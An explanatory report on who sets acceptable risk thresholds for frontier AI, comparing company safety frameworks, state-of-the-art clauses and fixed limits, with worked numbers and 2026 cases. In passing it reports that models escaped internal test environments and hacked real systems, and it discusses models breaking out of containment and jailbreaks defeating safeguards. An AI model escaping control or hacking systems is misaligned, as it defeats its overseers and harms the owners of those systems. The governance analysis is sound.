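# Who sets the acceptable level of risk for deploying advanced AI: developers, "state of the art" clauses, or fixed numeric limits

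## What is a risk threshold, and who could set one?

A risk threshold for artificial intelligence is a limit on the acceptable risk of serious harm, expressed in terms of the harm's likelihood and severity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, began writing looser thresholds of their own in 2023, in policies usually called safety frameworks. Releasing a frontier model always involves a decision about acceptable risk, even if nobody writes it down.

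There are three main ways to make that decision. Each developer can declare its own threshold. A legal clause can require developers to match the "state of the art", the most advanced safety practice available. Or an outside body, such as a legislature or a regulator, can fix a limit for all developers, possibly as a number.

In late 2026 the choice between them is a practical one. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul wanted to define the point at which risks from frontier models become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has yet published a single authoritative set of thresholds. Models have started to reach the thresholds that companies set for themselves. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.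 Two weeks earlier, Constantin had reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On November 30, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Outside the industry, Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, called for clear triggers for action in place of purely voluntary safeguards (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026).

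### Likelihood, severity and the novice case

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm, which helps in ranking risks but hides the difference between likely small harms and unlikely large ones. A 1-in-10 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but a regulator may want to treat them differently. A risk threshold therefore usually specifies both quantities, by setting a maximum probability for harm of a given severity.

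Suppose a developer has just trained a new model, and its tests suggest that the model might help someone with basic technical training but no special expertise to make a known pathogen and cause a mass-casualty event. The model would also be useful to millions of other people, including medical researchers. The developer has to decide whether to release it.

In this novice case, the severity is fairly clear, perhaps thousands of deaths. The likelihood is much harder to estimate because it depends not only on the model but also on how many people want to carry out such an attack, what materials they can get, and how often the developer's filters stop them. Risk managers distinguish the inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains with them in place.

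Many AI developers instead reason about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each release can add a little risk, and the total can grow large without any single comparison showing it.

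### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives this example of a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a stated number of percentage points. Aviation has the best-known threshold of this form, a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. According to the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, this kind of threshold has the most direct link to harm among the usual candidates, but it is hard to apply because AI has little accident history and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

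A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, used as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has one that closely matches the novice case. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse before release. The framework gives rough figures for severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no figure for likelihood and says only that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

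Reaching a capability threshold therefore does not prove that the risk is unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as using two thresholds in sequence, one for an ability that could enable extreme harm and another for whether training or deployment is acceptable once a model has that ability. Some people want a stricter rule, a "red line", which prohibits a capability whatever the safeguards. Capability thresholds also provide little information about who is likely to attempt an attack, and two models with identical test scores can carry different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to vetted laboratories.

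Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26 (Center for Data Innovation). Training compute is easy to check, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But more efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a large model can exceed it and still be harmless.

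Experts mostly see compute as a first filter. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and ran a public consultation with 45 participants for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In the consultation, 25 people called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 said compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold.

Capability thresholds are now the most common type in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an effective compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. That description is fair, but the Forum represents the companies that chose them.

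### From a tolerable risk to a testable ability

The different kinds of threshold can be used together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability thresholds as easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds as a foundation for decisions, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because they see regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define them.

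Some invented numbers show how the link would work in the novice case. A simple model of the added risk is

added risk per year ≈ attempts per year × share that safeguards miss × added chance of success per attempt.

Suppose the risk threshold allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. If analysts estimate that 50 novices a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that safeguards would stop nine in ten of them, five would get through. To stay within the threshold, the model could raise each of those five novices' chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000.

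No trial with volunteers could measure a difference that small. So the evaluators identify an ability that would plausibly push the figure over the limit, such as guiding novices through a laboratory step they normally fail. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which testers can check for.

The weakness of this method is that the capability threshold depends on a guess about the number of attempts. If the analysts had guessed 500 attempts instead of 50, the allowance would shrink to 1 in 500,000 and the capability threshold would have to be much stricter, even though the acceptable level of risk had not changed. Experts who met at the AI Action Summit raised the same difficulty of translating between risk and capability, according to the OECD's summary of their discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (not the 2024 paper of the same title).

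Support for the approach also differs by sector. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Experts outside the private sector averaged 0.70, while private-sector experts averaged −0.08. The size of the gap is uncertain because private-sector experts made up only about a fifth of the sample.

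### Four decisions inside one threshold

Setting a risk threshold involves at least four decisions, and different people can make them.

Somebody has to choose the acceptable level of risk. In the novice case, this means deciding how much added chance of a massacre is tolerable in exchange for everything else the model can do, and no laboratory result can settle that. The experts in the OECD discussion described thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and warned that a precise probability can conceal the value judgement behind it. The choice also depends on whose losses count. Risk-bearing capacity, a standard technique for companies, measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. It does not measure how much risk the public should bear, so a risk that is acceptable by one standard could be alarming by the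 other.

Translating the level into something measurable leaves a lot of room for judgment, as the arithmetic above shows, even though it looks more technical than choosing the level. The people who do it pick the attack scenarios, the number of attackers and the margin for error. A strict limit translated with generous assumptions can permit more risk than a looser limit translated with cautious ones.

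Then somebody must judge whether a particular model, with its particular safeguards, meets the threshold. Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts agreed most strongly with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which had an average score of 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds get set averaged 1.54.

If a company breaches a risk threshold, enforcement might mean a delayed release, extra safeguards, a fine or an order to withdraw the model. Most experts thought that the company should disclose the breach, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

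One company can make all four decisions itself. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts can advise, but the company makes the final decision.

### Three arrangements

The table shows who would take each decision under each arrangement in its pure form.

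| Decision | Self-declared threshold | State-of-the-art clause | Limit fixed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable level | The developer | Nobody fixes a level; the most advanced available practice serves as the standard | A legislature or regulator |
| Translating it into something measurable | The developer | The developer, guided by peers, researchers and standards bodies | A regulator or standards body, or the developer with a regulator's approval |
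| Judging whether a model meets it | The developer, sometimes with outside testers it invites | The developer first, then a regulator or court | A regulator or accredited third party, using the developer's evidence |
| Enforcing the answer | The developer's management and board | A regulator or court | A regulator or court |

The developer in the novice case would face a different question under each. With a self-declared threshold, it asks whether the model has crossed a line in the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. With a state-of-the-art clause, it asks whether its tests and safeguards match the best available in the field. This duty gets heavier as practice improves, but the clause doesn't define how many deaths at what probability would be too many. With an outside limit, the developer has to show that the model stays within a bound somebody else chose, regardless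 of its competitors' records.

A limit set from outside need not be a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone would regard as unacceptable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as the shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better predictors score lower. Such a limit would cap general ability, and somebody would still have to work out how that cap relates to the chance of an attack.

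Few of the experts in the survey wanted either companies or governments to set thresholds alone. Companies alone scored −1.43, the lowest of all the statements, and governments alone scored −0.42. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03. Respondents generally favoured giving several groups a role at once. These answers date from autumn 2024, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool.

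A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which the developer chooses the level of risk and the law penalises it for ignoring its own policy. Companies already relate their own policies to legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and described its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

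## What thresholds have AI developers declared?

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the threshold at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep below it. Each company could choose its own threshold. Anthropic had already published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

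Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published the safety frameworks they promised: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, signed the commitment but published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed it nor published a framework.

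The companies made a promise about intolerable risk but then mostly set capability thresholds. They generally let their own executives judge whether the residual risk is tolerable.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds for models that help novices in almost the same terms. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's equivalent is its "High" threshold.

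Crossing either threshold triggers safeguards but does not prevent release. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving what it calls its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, vetting for users who need an exemption, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OpenAI requires a similar mix of safeguards before external release.

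Both companies have a second threshold for models that would help people who are already skilled, but their responses to it differ. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies to a model that could "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or that could use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of engineering a biological threat without a person. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It had not specified any when it published the framework in April 2025, so the length of a halt would depend partly on how quickly the company wrote its own standard.

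Anthropic's version of the threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. In the company's example, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19.

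Anthropic does not promise to stop at that point. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats. In a separate column, it lists much stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

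### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Crossing the threshold triggers the same security and misuse safeguards as in biology. OpenAI also requires protection against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company, since a model that is good enough at hacking could break out of the systems meant to contain it.

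A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The response is again to halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at this level.

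Besides its two thresholds for weapons, Anthropic's policy has one for AI that automates research and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems trusted widely enough that they could carry out serious sabotage. It has no cyber threshold.

Other developers set their thresholds differently. In the 2025 texts that Stelling and colleagues read, Meta began with outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", which it linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It was the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four risk areas the reviewers looked for, including harmful manipulation.

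### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy and can accept any residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The company states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

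Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision together. They send it, with the evidence, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to commissioning a yearly outside review, which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

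Such arrangements are unusual in the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated risk executive, while the median company scored zero.

### Numbers for harm, words for likelihood

Several companies define catastrophic harm numerically. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe can therefore differ by a factor of twenty or more, even between two documents from the same company.

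None of these figures comes with a maximum probability. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not say what those levels are. The omission is a little surprising, because OpenAI says in the same document that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has, however, been cautious about capability thresholds, treating models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out.

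Anthropic (2026) said its periodic Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but its August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely".

The most numerical thresholds concern AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, or for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Even these thresholds required some interpretation. Anthropic has revised its definition twice in 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

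Critics have focused on the verbal standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High standard for safeguards "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would suffice. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's text gives this strong claim some support, because OpenAI presents its detailed safeguards as illustrations and leaves the chief executive free to accept whatever risk remains.

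### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, made the most detailed comparison. They derived 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each of the twelve frameworks on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

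The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each group by how important they judged each one to be.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
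| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The right-hand column includes the criteria for risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept. On those criteria alone, every company scored below 10% except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%).

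Meta scored 75% for describing in words what it wanted to prevent, but no company scored above 10% for stating its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

The ranking is less solid than the general finding. Anthropic leads only because of its 49% governance score, and without the governance criteria OpenAI would lead by about three points. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. These limitations don't account for the low scores for risk tolerance, which hardly differ among the twelve companies.

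A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. Better drafting could clearly raise the scores, but there is less good practice to copy in risk analysis and evaluation, where the same company would score only 39%, the lowest of the four groups of criteria.

### Is the science ready for numbers?

The companies' main defence is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to set a number. Anthropic's first policy did include a numerical safety margin, which required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024, explaining that evaluators could not yet say with confidence how large the buffer needed to be. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had never been designed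 to establish the buffer, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic now prefers to ask for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, without specifying what the argument must contain. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Other developers take a similar position. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, calls its misalignment thresholds "exploratory" and therefore sets no risk acceptance criteria for them. Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

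This is a reasonable defence for leaving out probabilities. As the novice case showed, changing one guess about the number of attackers can shift an estimate tenfold, and a company that published a precise figure might only be hiding that guess.

Immature evaluation science is a weaker defence of the other gaps. A company does not need better evaluations to ask outsiders how much risk they would accept, or to explain how it reached its own answer. Companies could also set some useful numeric targets now. Stelling and colleagues suggest a target such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Testers routinely attempt jailbreaks and can count how many work, yet no company has committed to a figure. Attackers adapt, so companies would need to measure the rate again after release.

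### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A company with no fixed number for acceptable risk can instead judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. For a single release, this reasoning is hard to fault. If an equally capable model is freely available elsewhere, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives people of its benefits.

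The problem appears over a series of releases. Suppose that the models on the market add 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people, and that each new release raises this figure by 10%. The first takes it to 1.1 in 10,000. A reviewer who compares the new model only with the last one will see a small increase, probably smaller than the error in the estimate, and approve it. The next reviewer sees the same small increase and approves that too. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

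1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

The annual chance is now about 2.6 in 10,000, although no single decision looked reckless. If the reviewers had used a fixed baseline and allowed at most a 50% increase over it, they would have stopped the fifth release, which brings the total to 1.61 times the original level. Five companies that each release two models a year, and each treat the latest rival model as the baseline, would reach ten releases in a year.

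Some company thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting as tools improve, but it gets harder to apply each year because evaluators have to work out what people could have done without tools that everyone now uses.

OpenAI measures a model's danger against a 2021 baseline but can judge its safeguards against the current market. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework made the comparison at an earlier step. According to Stelling and colleagues, its criterion for stopping development required that a model "uniquely enable"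 a threat scenario. A second model with the same ability might never meet that criterion. The EU's code of practice has its own rule for models that resemble ones already on the market.

Anthropic permits marginal reasoning but makes it harder to use. If such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

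### When a rival releases without safeguards

Marginal reasoning has its most direct effect in clauses about competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a way to respond to shifts in the industry.

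How much the clause would permit depends mostly on the condition about overall risk. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous attempts and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective than the rival, but the share of attempts that get through would rise from 10% to 55%. OpenAI itself would estimate the added harm, which would be small if every attacker would have used the rival's model anyway and large if many had access only to OpenAI's.

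In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but noted that it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite made the main commitments themselves depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

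Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

The list omits a close race against a careless rival, where a developer would give up the most by keeping a commitment. It also omits a novice with a pathogen, because a model can cross the first biological threshold long before it can automate research. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the list does not cover.

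GovAI welcomed the change with reservations, because it considered honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up, although no rule required it to (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside audits from developers. The company's policy already describes third-party oversight of all frontier developers as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

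## What happened when developers reached their own thresholds?

Self-declared thresholds had little practical effect while models stayed well short of them. That changed in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI built models that approached or crossed the thresholds in their own policies. Over the summer of 2026, models from several developers also escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems, as CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A threshold's value depends on whether it stopped or delayed anything, who made the decision, and how much of it outsiders could check.

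### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI, the policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version to let it lower its requirements if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

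By 2025 the policy also covered the more ordinary problem of late safeguards. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were, which was already a weaker commitment than pausing.

The clearest case of a self-declared threshold leading to stronger safeguards came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk from its models was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and says the whole standard proved feasible at reasonable cost.

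Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Besides the argument about careless competitors, it gave three reasons:

- Thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that did not settle whether they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle it either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.
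- Governments had not responded as it had hoped. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade them to act, but policy in Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

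Anthropic could have kept the policy's structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels.

GovAI adds another justification, that the old policy gave managers a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force their company to stop work.

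The critics' main argument is that a public promise changes a company's incentives. GovAI points out that breaking the promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. Publishing a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. GovAI also notes that under the old policy Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

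People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has said that the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause. One critic, commenting on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. GovAI was less troubled than others by the loss, partly because it had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. That position is reasonable, but it implies that the old promise was worth less than many people had thought.

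### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic changed many provisions besides the pause. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on GovAI's account of the first version and version 3.0.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Less prescriptive safeguards; a new threshold for AI research; a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more testing instead of automatic safeguards |
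| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | A new weapons threshold covering help to moderately resourced state programs; no more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; commitment to pause removed; regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals added |
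| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not list |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

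Anthropic relaxed the insider part of the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and had to meet the standard. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through an employee stealing the weights. The argument is plausible, but an outsider would find it easier to accept if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

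Version 3.0 also removed the lower threshold for AI research, which was a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Under the previous policy, the company had promised that when a model reached this threshold, it would produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new version kept only the higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and moved the demand for a strong argument into the recommendations for the whole industry.

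### Two thresholds, before and after

Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between February and July 2026, before publishing its August Risk Report. The February wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", probably because of automated research |
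| Novel weapons | A model could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons with potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | A model could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19 |

The new weapons threshold is harder to cross in one respect, because a model now has to replace a world-leading specialist rather than just help significantly. It is easier to cross in another, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A model that gave a capable team strong but partial help towards an extreme weapon would have crossed the February threshold but might not cross the current one. A model that fully replaced the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 might cross the current threshold, though it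 would not have crossed the February one. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to match the threat more closely.

The important change to the research threshold was in its baseline. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the rate of progress with the rate the company would expect if AI contributed little to research. In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had seen sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

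Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an index of AI capability rose 10 points a year during its fastest sustained period before AI did much of the research. Suppose also that other sources of progress are now running out, so the index would rise only 6 points this year without AI's help, but rises 12 with it.

- April test: 12 ≥ 2 × 6, so progress has doubled.
- July test: 12 ≥ 2 × 6, but 12 < 2 × 10, so it has not.

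Anthropic made this change deliberately. It explained that AI might be making progress much faster than it would be without AI, even if the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. In that case the trend could just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic also tightened the final condition, which in April required only that continuing the trend "could lead to" still greater acceleration. The July version required that this seem likely.

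Both versions are hard to meet. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress multiplies computing power by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double that rate would need a combined factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic soon came close to its reworded research threshold. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and thought that the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new wording took effect, although most of the relevant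 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. This is close to the situation it had excluded in July, in which AI maintains a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic might therefore have reached a different answer under the April wording, depending on how much progress it thought it would have made without AI.

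METR's review is the best outside check on any of the 2026 cases because METR, an independent group, saw the private evidence, publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented it, and gave a number. METR could not share everything it saw because Anthropic redacted material such as its forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up its competitors.

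### A threshold met by models that do not exist yet

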